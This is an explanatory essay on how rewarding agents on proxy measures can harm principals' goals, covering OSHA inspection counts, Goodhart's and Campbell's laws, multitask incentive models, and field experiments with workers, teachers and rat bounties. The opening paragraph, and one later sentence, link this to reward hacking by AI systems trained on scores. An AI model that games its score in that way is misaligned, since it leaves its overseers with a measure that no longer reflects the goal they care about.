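# How Rewarding Agents on Proxy Measures Harms the Goals of Those They Serve

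## Principals, agents and proxy measures

A principal is a person or body that hands a task to someone else, and an agent is the person, office or firm that carries it out. Shareholders delegate to managers, for example, and ministries to inspectors. Economists and political scientists speak of a principal–agent problem because the agent has its own interests and the principal usually sees too little of the work to know whether it served the principal's goal. The principal therefore counts something it can see, then pays, promotes or punishes the agent based on the count. This often works well enough, but agents can also deliver what the principal counts while leaving the principal further from what it wanted. When the agent is an AI system trained to maximise a score, researchers call this failure reward hacking.

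### An office that pays by the inspection

A labour ministry, for example, wants fewer people hurt at work. It cannot watch its inspectors all day or see the accidents they prevent, such as by making a factory owner put a guard on a saw. It can see finished reports, so it pays each inspector $50 per completed inspection and moves anyone who completes fewer than ten in a week to a desk job. The ministry is the principal, the inspectors are its agents, and safety is the goal. The number of completed inspections is a proxy measure, a countable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to observe. Ten a week is a target, a level of the proxy measure to which the principal attaches a reward or punishment.

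Suppose a small shop takes two hours to inspect and a chemical plant takes forty. In a forty-hour week, an inspector can earn $1,000 by inspecting twenty shops. An inspector who spends the week on the plant earns $50 and is moved to a desk job. If the plant is where people are likely to die, the pay scheme steers inspectors away from the place that most needs them. Economists have a formal model of how effort shifts towards whatever pays. Some inspectors may go further and record three floors of one empty office building as three inspections. This is gaming, which means raising the proxy measure through actions that do not serve the principal's goal. An inspector who sticks to shops is not quite gaming, since shop inspections improve safety a little, but the pay scheme still does harm because the plant goes uninspected.

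A real regulator, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), came fairly close to this invented example. The workplace safety law it enforces sets no quota of inspections, but OSHA (2019) acknowledged in a white paper that their number "has always been an important metric". Area offices had goals for how many to conduct, according to Safety News Alert's *Fewer OSHA inspections but more impact*. The law firm Haynes Boone (2016) pointed out that a simple inspection counted for as much as a complicated one, which in effect penalized offices that took on complicated ones. OSHA conceded that the count had "created an unintended incentive", according to the National Insulation Association's *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) Inspection Weighting*. The parallel with the ministry is loose, because OSHA set goals for offices and did not pay by the inspection. The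 concession is also only the agency's judgement of its own incentives, not a count of injuries at plants that inspectors skipped.

In October 2015, OSHA began to weight its inspections, giving one unit for a routine inspection and up to nine for a complex one. Its head, David Michaels, had told a safety conference the month before that "all inspections aren't equal," according to National Law Review's *Complex OSHA Inspections to Get More Attention Under New Enforcement Weighting*. A directive from OSHA (2019) changed the scale, giving seven units to criminal and other significant cases, and an Enforcement Impact Index replaced it in fiscal year 2025. The index gives weight to inspections that use significant resources, target particular hazards or address the agency's priority goals, according to OSHA's *2024 Enforcement Summary*. These criteria are better than a simple count of inspections,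 but the index is still a proxy because it doesn't measure injuries prevented.

### Shirking, corruption and proxy failure

When a principal's goal suffers, the agent is only sometimes at fault, though the principal will be tempted to blame the agent. An agent who shirks does less than the task requires, like an inspector who goes home at noon after only six inspections. A corrupt agent breaks the terms, for instance by filing reports on workplaces that nobody visited. In a proxy failure, the agent meets the terms and the goal still suffers, as when an inspector earns full pay for twenty honest reports on harmless shops.

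The right remedy depends on which of these has happened, because a remedy for one can make another worse. A higher fee per inspection will get the idle inspector to work, but it will also give inspectors more reason to visit twenty shops instead of the chemical plant. Auditors who check reports against visits will catch the inspector who invents them, but they will find nothing wrong with the twenty shops, because those visits took place.

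The line between corruption and proxy failure depends on the agreed terms, which people argue about afterwards. The psychologist Donald Campbell (1976) described one such dispute in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*. Schools in Texarkana brought in contractors to give undereducated children extra teaching, with pay that depended on each pupil's gains in test scores. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to items on the final test. They replied that the agreed goal was simply a higher score on that test. Most people found this scandalous, and it is hard to see it as anything but cheating. But Campbell added that people continued to dispute whether contractors could drill pupils on similar items from other tests. That case is harder to judge because nobody has leaked the exam, yet the pupils may still learn little except how to pass it.

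Campbell used "corruption" for both falsified records and honest work redirected towards improving a number, so his examples need sorting by type.

### Why principals count at all

Distance is the most obvious reason. In the early years of American involvement in Vietnam, as Campbell told it, the South Vietnamese and American militaries put out estimates of enemy casualties that were unbelievably large and that no one could verify. The body count was a reform. It covered only the enemy dead left on the battlefield, and so gave headquarters a conservative figure that someone could check. Then commanders began to judge battalions by it, and units in the field acquired a new goal, that of having bodies to count. (Campbell went on to explain a lieutenant's part in the massacre of villagers at My Lai by this pressure, which is a far larger conclusion than his evidence can bear.)

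Observing an agent may be too expensive even for a principal who is nearby. To learn whether an inspector made a factory safer, the ministry would have to send a second inspector, or wait years for accident figures and then work out how much of the change the first inspector caused. Clarence Ridley and Herbert Simon encountered this problem in 1938, when they reviewed ways of evaluating police, libraries and other city services. According to *Holding Accountability to Account*, they thought an agency's effort and competence could never be separated from the conditions in which it worked. They also found the objectives of public services hard to define, and judged quantitative measures mostly inappropriate for these services.

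Principals kept counting anyway, partly because they need a rule they can enforce. An inspector demoted for "doing little for safety" can dispute the judgement at length, but he has much less to dispute if he was demoted for completing six inspections against a target of ten. The count also gives him some protection against a supervisor who merely dislikes him, an advantage that critics of crude numbers tend to overlook.

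Once a measure exists, managers find further uses for it. Behn's *Why Measure Performance?* lists eight purposes for which public managers measure performance, including budgeting, motivating and learning, and argues that no single measure suits all eight. Learning and motivating conflict most directly. InformIT's *The Intended Uses of Performance Measurement in Organizations* explains that managers who measure to motivate want people to react to the measure, while those who measure for information have to avoid any reaction. For example, a ministry might count inspections only to plan its budget, using the count as a proxy measure but not as a target. Promoting people based on the count would make it a target too, and probably a worse guide for the budget.

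### The classic statements

When a principal rewards an agent on a proxy measure, the measure can stop giving the principal the information it used to, and the principal's goal can suffer. Discussions of the subject tend to treat these as one problem, but the five most cited authors did not all claim both, and none of them showed that every measure fails.

V. F. Ridgway's 1956 paper, *Dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements*, described how performance measures can damage the goal they are meant to serve, drawing on cases from factories and public offices. Martin's summary of the paper describes several of these cases. When superiors judged public employment interviewers by the number of interviews they held, the interviewers rushed and placed very few applicants. Investigators with a quota of eight cases a month picked quick, easy ones at the end of the month, while more urgent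 and difficult cases waited. Managers intent on monthly production records neglected repairs. Ridgway doubted that adding more measures would help, because staff who face several must guess whether a gain on one is worth a loss on another. Combining measures into a weighted score removes some of the guesswork, but when the US Air Force used such a score, it led to role conflicts, lower morale and antagonism between crews.

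Ridgway also argued that people tend to read a measure as a definition of what matters in their job, even when managers introduced it purely for information. *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, a note on psychsafety.com, identifies this as the most quoted point. If he is right, a proxy measure can act like a target before anyone attaches a reward to it. Still, Ridgway objected only to the indiscriminate use of quantitative measures, which he called "undoubtedly useful" in a passage that Ness Labs' *The fallacy of “what gets measured gets managed”* reprints.

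Campbell argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to track. This is now called Campbell's law, though he presented it as two laws. His best illustration comes from Chicago, where people trusted the census but distrusted the voting figures, even though the vote was surrounded by elaborate precautions and the census by very few. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had long decided jobs, money and power, while politicians had made little use of the census until recently.

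Campbell stated his laws for "at least" the United States and called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal". His paper also contains an exception, the cost-of-living index, which he said already had a place in political decisions but seemed "relatively immune to distortion". Heavy use therefore does not guarantee corruption, and Campbell wanted researchers to find out what protected such indices.

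Charles Goodhart's claim was narrower and came out of monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for a monetary aggregate, a measure of the total stock of money, to control inflation. Each bank chose the aggregate that had moved most steadily with national income. Economists at the Bank of England had thought such relationships a useful guide to policy, and Hacche re-examined them with newer data in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*. By 1975 many of the relationships had broken down. That July, Goodhart presented his paper at a conference in Sydney, whose proceedings the Reserve Bank of Australia published the next year. He remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities use it for control.

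In a first-person account in Central Bank Online's *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls his law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He had noticed that the breakdown looked worst in exactly the monetary aggregates that central banks had chosen as targets, which the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 could not easily explain. Chance may explain part of this pattern. A bank that picks whichever relationship has looked steadiest will tend to pick one that was steady partly by luck, and that relationship can break down whether or not anyone reacts to the target. The monetary case also resembles that of the inspectors only loosely, since no central bank had delegated the control of inflation to the borrowers and depositors whose behaviour it was trying to predict.

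The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She adapted it from a similar line by Keith Hoskin. *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997) is about the audit of British universities, and one of its examples is the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more everyone expects them to get one. Her sentence is unqualified, and it is too strong as a universal law. It also describes only what happens to the measure, not what happens to the goal. If nearly every student earns an upper second because the teaching has improved, the grade is a poorer signal but the university is closer to its goal.

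In "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" (1975), the management scholar Steven Kerr argued, mostly from examples, that organisations often reward the behaviour they hope to discourage and fail to reward the behaviour they want. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but base promotions on publications. A list of publications does not measure teaching at all, so this is not really a case of a bad proxy, and the same is true of some of Kerr's other examples. His argument assumes that rewards work. People do what they are rewarded for, so a manager who dislikes what they do should look at what the organisation rewards.

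### Questions to ask of a case

These claims differ so much that it helps to analyze a case before using it as evidence for any of them. Police clearance rates, an example Campbell took from Jerome Skolnick's 1960s research, illustrate how to do this with five questions.

1. What did the principal want? The public and its officials wanted the police to solve crimes, and presumably to have the right people punished for them.
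2. What did it count? It counted the proportion of crimes that the police had solved.
3. What did it reward or punish? A department with a low rate came under considerable pressure from administrators and the public.
4. What could the agent do? Officers could leave a complaint unrecorded until they had solved it, and this was hard to check because nobody else kept a record of complaints. They could also help a burglar whom they had caught in the act to a lighter sentence, the lighter the more old burglaries he confessed to. Hiding complaints is corruption. The bargaining is closer to a proxy failure, since Campbell describes plea bargains as a "semilegal custom" and probably harmless in most instances.
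5. Who bore the loss? The police did not, and neither did the burglar. Skolnick believed that many of the confessions were false, and if so the loss fell on households whose cases the police had closed while the actual thief was still at large. Those households would have had no way of knowing it, and in the clearance rate their burglaries counted as solved.

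## When effort follows the measure

An inspector who fills his week with small shops is working honestly. He has forty hours to divide, and some ways of dividing them earn him more than others. Economists once had trouble describing his position because their standard model of incentive pay gave the agent only one task. In that model, a principal rewards output to get more work out of the agent. The principal limits the reward only because output also depends on luck, and a cautious agent wants extra money for carrying the risk. If that risk were the only reason to limit incentive pay, employers would pay by results far more often than they do. Many pay a fixed wage even where they have good measures of output.

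Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained much of this by giving the agent several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. A reward then both makes people work harder and steers their attention towards the duties that pay. Their leading example was the American dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to give up on curiosity, creative thinking and practice in speaking and writing, and to teach the basic skills that appear on standardized tests. The opponents said a fixed wage would be better than a reward for those skills alone. They can be right in a model with two tasks, but a model with one task cannot represent their argument.

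### Why a fixed wage can be best

Suppose the labour ministry pays its inspectors a flat salary. They will work forty hours for it, out of habit or professional pride, and they don't mind whether they spend the time in shops or at the chemical plant, so the ministry can get a week at the plant by asking for it. If the ministry then adds $50 for each finished report, inspectors earn an extra $25 an hour in the shops and $1.25 an hour at the plant, so they move all their hours to the shops. Cutting the fee to $5 doesn't bring them back, because they still earn twenty times as much extra per hour in the shops. They will go to the plant only if the fee is zero.

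Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a result of this kind for home renovation. A homeowner wants her builder to finish on time, which she can check, and to be careful and considerate, which she can't write into a contract. The proof assumes that a job done with no care is worth nothing to her. For a fixed price, the builder works as much as he is content to work and divides his time as she asks. A bonus for punctuality, however small, leads him to spend all his time on speed, which makes the job worthless. Paying him to be slow is no better than the fixed price, because he would then ignore the schedule entirely. The best contract therefore contains no incentive. This is true even if the builder is indifferent to risk, so the result doesn't depend on the older explanation that weak incentives protect workers from risk.

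Commercial construction contracts often reward timely completion, but home remodelling contracts seldom do, although delays are frequent and can badly disrupt a household. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to commercial work being more standardized, which lets a buyer specify and check its quality and so reward speed with less risk that quality will suffer. They also mention another explanation that fits the pattern, which is that homeowners change the design so often that a deadline clause would become void.

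The proof depends on an agent who works willingly without a bonus and has no preference among his tasks. If inspectors did nothing without a fee, a flat salary would buy nothing. And if an inspector himself cared about the plant, a fee of a few cents would not pull him away from it. (Firms may make use of such preferences: Chaigneau (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, argues that they do best to hire managers who lean towards whatever the firm measures badly.)

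Most agents probably fall somewhere in between, and give up part of the unmeasured task once the measured one starts to pay. For this case Holmstrom and Milgrom derived a formula for the best incentive strength, which is the amount by which the agent's reward changes with one more unit of the proxy measure. Let B₁ be what one more unit of effort on the measured task is worth to the principal, and B₂ the same for the unmeasured task. Let k be the effort that the agent withdraws from the unmeasured task for each unit he adds to the measured one. The best incentive strength is then

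(B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + R),

where R grows with the agent's dislike of risk and with the noise in the measure. The one-task model already had a term like R. The new part is the numerator, which subtracts the loss on the unmeasured task from the gain on the measured one. Say that a unit of effort is worth 1 in the shops and 3 at the plant. If an inspector drops a quarter of a unit at the plant for each unit he adds in the shops, the numerator is 1 − ¾, or ¼, and a weak reward is worth having. If he drops half a unit, the numerator is −½, and the ministry would do better to discourage shop inspections than to pay for them.

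The number k can also be negative. Drilling reading may make it easier for a teacher to get pupils to argue about what they have read, so rewarding the measured skill also increases effort on the unmeasured one. The best reward under the formula is then stronger than the measured skill alone would justify. Much of the quarrel over teachers' pay is implicitly about the sign and size of k.

Holmstrom and Milgrom found some support for their theory in how firms pay people. McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and so kept at least 90 cents of each extra dollar, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically got no explicit reward for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that because the franchisee also owns the future value of the business, a strong reward for today's sales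 won't tempt him to run it down. A salaried manager given the same reward would have little reason to look after it. Similarly, among firms that made electronic components, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own salespeople or used independent representatives was how hard it was to measure an individual's sales. These comparisons fit the theory, but the firms chose the arrangements themselves, so something other than measurement may also have differed.

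### The best piece rate

A piece rate is a fixed payment for each unit of whatever the principal counts. George Baker asked how high that payment should be in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992). In his model, as Holmstrom and Milgrom describe it, the agent can see circumstances that the principal cannot, and misallocates effort between them. For example, an inspector may know that visiting one workshop this morning could save a worker's hand, while visiting the one next door would prevent no harm. If he is paid per visit, he has no financial reason to choose the dangerous workshop. A good measure rises most with extra effort in the circumstances where that effort helps the principal most. When a measure doesn't do this, the best reward is weaker than the one-task model would suggest.

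The mathematics is the same whether effort varies between circumstances or between tasks, and two tasks are enough to show how it works. The version here follows Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*. An agent chooses an amount a₁ of one action and an amount a₂ of another. The value to the principal, V, and the proxy measure, P, are

V = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂

P = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂

so that f₁ is the good that one unit of action 1 does for the principal, and g₁ is what the same unit adds to the count. Distortion is the difference between how an action changes the proxy measure and how it changes the principal's goal, which here means the difference between the g's and the f's. Luck would affect both V and P, but this version leaves it out, because it doesn't change the choices of people who are indifferent to risk.

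The principal pays a salary plus b for each unit of P, so b is the incentive strength. Effort costs the agent ½a₁² + ½a₂², which makes each further unit of an action more burdensome than the last. One more unit of action 1 brings in bg₁ of pay and costs a₁ of effort, and the agent carries on until the two are equal. He treats action 2 in the same way. Therefore

a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂.

Neither f₁ nor f₂ appears. The agent may know exactly what would help the principal, but in this model that knowledge doesn't affect what he does.

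The surplus that the two of them can share is V minus the cost of effort. (The salary drops out because it only moves money from one to the other.) Putting the agent's choices into that expression gives

surplus = b(f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) − ½b²(g₁² + g₂²).

If the first bracket is positive, the surplus rises with b for a while and then falls, since effort becomes more burdensome while each unit of V is worth the same as before. It peaks at

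b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²),

which mathematicians shorten to (f·g)/(g·g). In Baker's setting, with equally likely circumstances in place of tasks, this is the average of f times g divided by the average of g squared.

A principal who could observe the actions and order them directly would ask for a₁ = f₁ and a₂ = f₂, for a surplus of ½(f·f). The best piece rate yields ½(f·g)²/(g·g). Dividing this by the ideal gives the share of the possible surplus that a piece rate can capture:

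(f·g)² / ((f·f)(g·g)).

The share is 1 if g points in exactly the same direction as f, and 0 if the two are at right angles.

Gibbons distinguishes between scale and alignment. Scale is easy to correct. If the ministry scored each inspection as two points instead of one, it could halve the payment per point and nothing else would change. No choice of b corrects poor alignment. A higher b makes the agent do more of everything the measure rewards, but always in the proportion g₁ to g₂, whereas the principal wants f₁ to f₂.

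### Neglect and damage

In a simplified version of the inspectors' case, f = (1, 3) and g = (1, 0). Effort in the shops is worth 1 per unit and effort at the plant is worth 3, but the ministry counts only the shops. The best piece rate is b = 1, at which the inspector does one unit of work in the shops and none at the plant, for a surplus of ½. Ideally, the inspector would do one unit in the shops and three at the plant, for a surplus of 5, so the ministry gets a tenth of what was possible. This is a case of neglect, in which the ministry is better off with the reward than without it, but most of what it wanted remains undone.

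If f = (1, −2) and g = (1, 1), both actions raise the measure equally, but action 2 harms the principal twice as much as action 1 helps. The agent does equal amounts of each because they pay the same, so value falls by one for every two units the measure rises, and any positive reward does harm. The formula gives b = −½, which fines the agent for raising the measure. That would make sense only if he could do negative amounts of an action, for example by undoing earlier harm. If he can't, the best piece rate is zero.

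| Incentive strength b | Neglect: measure | Neglect: value | Neglect: surplus | Damage: measure | Damage: value | Damage: surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 | −6 |

A principal who sees only the measure would be pleased with both agents, and more pleased with the one doing damage. The table also shows that a reward can be too strong in the case of neglect. At b = 2 the inspector makes some visits that aren't worth the effort, and this extra effort uses up the whole surplus.

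The car-repair shops of Sears, an American department store chain, come close to a case in which pursuing the measure damages the goal. Sears paid its mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers authorized. Necessary and unnecessary repairs both brought in profit, and mechanics misled customers into authorizing repairs they didn't need. Gibbons recounts that Sears abolished the scheme in 1992, when California officials were preparing to close the business throughout the state. The commissions rewarded the immediate profit from unnecessary repairs but didn't account for the harm to the company's reputation.

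Gibbons warns that the cost function in this model omits an important possibility, that the two actions compete for the agent's attention. In this model, doing more of one never makes the other harder. An inspector who neglects the plant would not have gone there without the fee either, so the fee doesn't reduce inspections there. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model the actions do compete, so a reward for inspecting shops can draw him away from the plant. Suppose a unit of inspection is worth 1 in the shops and 3 at the plant, and the inspector gives up k units at the plant for each unit he adds in the shops. Any reward for the shops then lowers total value if k is above one third. An uninspected plant looks the same in both cases, so the ministry could tell them apart only if it knew how often its inspectors went there before it introduced the fee.

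The model also shows why a principal should not choose a measure simply because it has tracked the goal well in the past. In the earlier example, where f = (1, −2) and g = (1, 1), suppose that before the reward, staff did varying amounts of action 1 out of habit and never did action 2. Value and measure were then equal for every person in every year, so they were perfectly correlated. The principal sees this, starts to pay on the measure, and gets both actions in equal amounts. The principal could not have seen this coming from the old records, because nobody had yet had a reason to do action 2.

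Luck can produce a misleading correlation too. In an example that Gibbons uses to explain Baker's later work, a division's earnings and the firm's share price may be highly correlated because both rise and fall with the business cycle. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, so a manager whose pay depends on them has reason to neglect the long run. The principal needs to know how much value would change if the agent did whatever raises the measure, and may not be able to learn this from records made before the reward was introduced. The same applies to a score used to train an AI system. Conversely, a measure that fluctuates a lot for reasons outside the agent's control may correlate poorly with the goal and still encourage the right actions. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) treats distortion and risk as separate properties of a measure and argues that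 many problems of incentive design are trade-offs between them.

### Speed and defects in Chinese factories

To find out whether a reward pulls effort away from an unmeasured task, a researcher has to measure that task without letting the workers know. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, did this in five factories in Fujian, China, between 2009 and 2012. The 126 workers packed or finished clocks, alarm devices and GPS attachments, or did small jobs on clock parts. Managers recorded each worker's output, but they checked at most 5% of the units for quality and kept no record of who had made those units, so a careless worker had little to fear. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly examined every unit and matched each defect to a worker and an hour.

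After a baseline round, each worker worked one round with a bonus and one without, usually on different days. A random half had the bonus first. After consulting the managers, the researchers set an hourly target, on average 24% above the baseline mean, and a payment for each unit beyond it. The payments came to about 40% of base pay. In the round without a bonus, workers got a letter encouraging them to work hard, so that the comparison would separate the effect of the money from the effect of attention.

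With the bonus, workers produced 16.2% more per hour than with the letter alone, and their defect rate was 72.4% higher. Defects were rare, so the absolute increase was small. On average, workers made 1.2% of the mistakes they could have made in the round with the letter, and 1.6% in the round with the bonus. This difference in simple averages falls just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. The 72.4% figure is larger and statistically stronger, and comes from a regression that compares each worker with his or her own record in other rounds. Output still rose after subtracting defects. A manufacturer might accept that trade for wall clocks, but should perhaps be more cautious with burglar alarms, where a defect can do more harm.

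Faster work might also produce more accidental mistakes, even if workers pay as much attention to quality as before. Hong and colleagues respond that the letter alone raised output by about 9% over the baseline, and their regression found no significant increase in defects, so working faster does not in itself seem to cause errors. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because the letter increased speed less than the bonus did, and the simple averages show defects rising from 0.9% to 1.2% in the letter round as well.

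The effect also depended on how the factory normally paid its workers. Among workers on a flat hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29.0% and the defect rate by 97.0%. Among workers already on piece rates, it raised output by only 3.7%, with no significant change in defects. The published version, by Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), again finds a significant loss of quality only among the flat-wage workers. The researchers speculated that people on piece rates were already working near their limits, so the bonus could do little to raise their output further. Bartel (2017), in *Multitasking at work*, takes the contrast as a reason not to generalize from any one introduction of incentives.

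Piece rates may still harm quality. In the researchers' model, a worker puts less effort into quality on a piece rate than on a flat wage. The piece-rate workers may therefore have traded quality for quantity long before the experiment, which measured only the effect of a further bonus. The researchers also did not assign the wage systems at random. Factories had chosen them to suit their main products, and the flat-wage and piece-rate groups did different jobs.

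Hong and colleagues described earlier studies as mixed, with most showing little loss of quality, and thought the difference depended on whether managers could observe quality. An earlier experiment in one of the same factories paid a bonus for quantity on jobs where managers could observe quality, and it found no loss of quality. When the *Journal of Public Economics* paid its referees to submit reports by a deadline, the reports came in faster. The quality of the recommendations to the editor, who knew who had written them, did not suffer, though the anonymous reports to authors got slightly shorter. At a company that installed car windshields, output rose after it moved from salaries to piece rates, but installers had to replace any defective windshield at their own cost. In all three cases, somebody could hold workers accountable for quality even though no bonus depended on it.

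### Teachers paid by test scores

Experiments in Kenya and India have also tested incentives for teachers, the workers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example. *Teacher Incentives*, by Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, studied a prize scheme in rural Kenyan primary schools. An early version of the paper found that teachers were absent 20% of the time, so they had plenty of room to increase their effort. The researchers randomly assigned 50 schools to the scheme and 50 to a comparison group. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, teachers of grades 4 to 8 in the scheme's schools could win prizes for two years from 1998 if their school was among the top-scoring or most improved. The prizes were comparable in size to American merit pay, and teachers in 24 of the schools won one.

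Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2008) feared that schools might raise their averages by making weak pupils repeat a year or drop out, which they considered more harmful than teaching to the test. The scheme therefore gave a low score to any pupil who missed the exam. This rule seems to have worked, since the dropout rate did not change and more of the enrolled pupils took the exams.

Scores rose on the exams that counted towards the prizes, but not on other exams. Teachers did not come to school more often or set more homework, but they held more sessions to prepare pupils for the test. *Teacher Incentives*, a National Bureau of Economic Research digest of the study's early version, adds that the gains "evaporated after the end of the incentive program". Teachers seem to have found a way to raise the measured scores a lot while adding very little to what pupils learned.

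This was mostly neglect. The researchers found no fall in scores on the exams that didn't count, and they did not find that teachers set less homework or were absent more often. The scheme did not achieve what its sponsors presumably wanted, and pupils spent extra hours on exam practice, but there is no sign that they learned less than they would have without it. Critics who cite Kenya as proof that test-based pay damages education claim more than the trial found.

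Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman got a better result in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Their experiment covered 500 schools and about 55,000 pupils, according to Marginal Revolution's *Teacher Performance Pay* (2009). Some schools paid bonuses to individual teachers, and others paid them to the staff as a group. Two further groups received a cash grant or an extra teacher, with no conditions attached, and a control group received nothing. The bonuses depended on pupils' average improvement in tests that outsiders administered. They were small, averaging 3% of annual pay according to an early draft, *Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries*.

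That draft reports gains of 0.19 standard deviations in one of the two tests and 0.12 in the other. A gain of 0.19 would move a pupil from the middle of the class to just above the 57th percentile, which is decent for so little money. More surprisingly, *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2009) reports that pupils in the bonus schools also did better in subjects that carried no bonus. Individual and group bonuses worked equally well in the first year, and individual bonuses did better in the second. Schools with bonuses also did better than those that received extra resources of similar value. A PDEL summary from the University of California, San Diego, also titled *Teacher Performance Pay*, says that the bonuses were three times as cost-effective as the extra resources, and that the researchers found no harmful gaming and no difference in how many pupils left.

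The Indian result is evidence that paying for one thing need not reduce another. If teachers had a fixed stock of effort and moved it towards the subjects with a bonus, scores in the other subjects should have fallen, but they rose. One plausible reason is that the skills overlap. A child who learns to read better can also make more sense of a textbook in another subject. In the two-task model, the action that raises the measure would then also have a large f, because it has benefits beyond the test. A teacher who prepares properly for one lesson may also find it easier to prepare for the next, which would make k negative.

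Spare effort may have helped as well. A teacher who had been doing little can do more for the subjects with a bonus without doing less for the others. But this can't explain the whole pattern. Kenyan teachers had time to spare, and the prizes didn't bring them to school more often. In China, too, quality fell among the workers who seem to have had the most effort to spare. Spare effort makes a strong response to a reward possible, but the effect on the principal depends on which action people choose.

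The schemes may have influenced that choice. A Kenyan school had to place well among the competing schools to win anything, whereas an Indian teacher's bonus depended on the pupils' average improvement. If extra exam-practice sessions were the easiest way to climb the Kenyan ranking, teachers had little reason to try slower methods, especially as the scheme would last only two years. The Indian tests may also have been harder to coach for, so that teaching the material was the easiest way to raise scores. The factory workers had an even easier option, which was to skimp on a step that nobody would trace back to them and earn more money within the hour.

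None of the three experiments varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The teacher experiments also leave part of the original American dispute open, because opponents of test-based pay worried about curiosity and creative thinking, and the researchers measured unrewarded learning mostly with other exams. Kenyan schools may have had little of either to lose. Glewwe and colleagues observed that most teaching in many developing countries is by rote, so they thought there was very little risk that teachers would cut back on creative work. A school where teachers already spend much of the day on discussion and essays would have more to lose.

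## Bounties and the manufacture of what is counted

The factory workers in Fujian skimped on quality, but they still made clocks. Some schemes allow a worse response because they pay for a token, meaning an object or record that is supposed to prove that something useful has happened. A rat's tail is supposed to prove that a rat is dead, and a conviction that a robber is off the road. Principals like these schemes because they don't have to hire, train or supervise anyone. They just pay whoever hands over the tail. But that person may have found a way to get tails that doesn't reduce the number of rats in the town, or that increases it.

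### When a false unit pays

Suppose a town pays r for each tail. Let c be what it costs someone to produce a true unit, by catching and killing a rat that lives in the town, and let d be the cost of producing a false one, say by raising a rat in a cage. A counterfeiter gets caught with probability p and then suffers a penalty F, which includes losing the reward. Counterfeiting is the better business if

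d + pF < c and d + pF < r.

Producing a false unit is profitable only if its cost plus the expected penalty is less than the reward, and it is better than producing a true unit only if that total is also less than the true unit's cost. Suppose a town pays 10 cents per rat tail, a wild rat takes 6 cents' worth of work to catch, and a caged one costs 3 cents to raise. If the fine is 50 cents and the town catches one false tail in 25, the expected penalty is 2 cents. A farmed tail then costs 5 cents, one cent less than a hunted one. If the town checks twice as often, a farmed tail costs 7 cents and hunting is better.

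Hunting is better only while there are rats to hunt. Someone who has caught every rat nearby still makes 3 cents on each one he farms, so for him only the second inequality matters. The first inequality also changes as rats get scarce, because each wild rat takes longer to catch while a caged rat costs the same as before. A bounty that works therefore pushes hunters towards farming. The town could stop the farming by setting the reward below the full cost of a farmed tail, but hunters would then give up once a wild rat cost more to catch than the town paid, so without better checks the bounty can reduce the number of rats but can't eliminate them.

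How much damage this does depends on how people make the false units. Some only fake the token. When the US Army post at Fort Benning in Georgia paid $40 for each feral pig's tail in 2007 and 2008, some people reportedly bought tails from meat processors and sold them to the Army. That wastes money and spoils the count, but it adds no pigs. Other people produce more of the thing the principal is paying to reduce. When the token is a conviction or a corpse, the cheapest way to produce one may be to harm somebody. The inequalities have the same form in all these cases because the only costs they include are the counterfeiter's own. A victim's loss affects the counterfeiter's decision only if it makes a penalty more likely or more severe.

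### Rat tails in Hanoi

The best-known case backed by archival research comes from Hanoi in 1902. The French had rebuilt the city as a colonial capital and put modern sewers under their own quarter. Brown rats arriving on ships and trains from China thrived there, and French residents reported rats climbing out of their toilets. Scientists had recently learned that rat fleas spread plague, and plague was moving out of southern China, so colonial health officials panicked. The historian Michael Vann recounts this in an interview by Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*.

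The city first hired Vietnamese catchers to go into the sewers. They were paid one cent per dead rat at first, then two cents and, by 1904, four, according to The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails*. The work was horrible, and at one point the sewer workers went on strike. The authorities then offered one cent to anyone in the city who brought in a rat's tail. They asked for tails because nobody wanted thousands of dead rats at city hall, as Vann told Gilbert (2018) in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*. This made the proxy measure much worse, because a rat that has lost its tail can still breed.

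Vann came across the episode in a French archive, in a file of about a hundred printed forms that recorded the rats killed in two districts from April to July. The first days' totals were in the hundreds. Murder Is Everywhere (2017), a blog that retells his research, reports 7,985 rats killed in the last week of April and 15,041 on May 30 alone. It puts the peak at 20,112 on June 21, whereas Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902* has 20,114 on June 12. The totals then fell to a few thousand a day, then a few dozen, and the last form recorded none.

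These figures can't support a claim of fraud. Saigoneer and The Week both credit the huge June totals to the hired catchers, before the public was offered a bounty, while Franceschini dates a bounty to April. If Saigoneer and The Week are right, the most famous numbers in the story are counts of rats that really died. The forms also didn't record why the totals collapsed.

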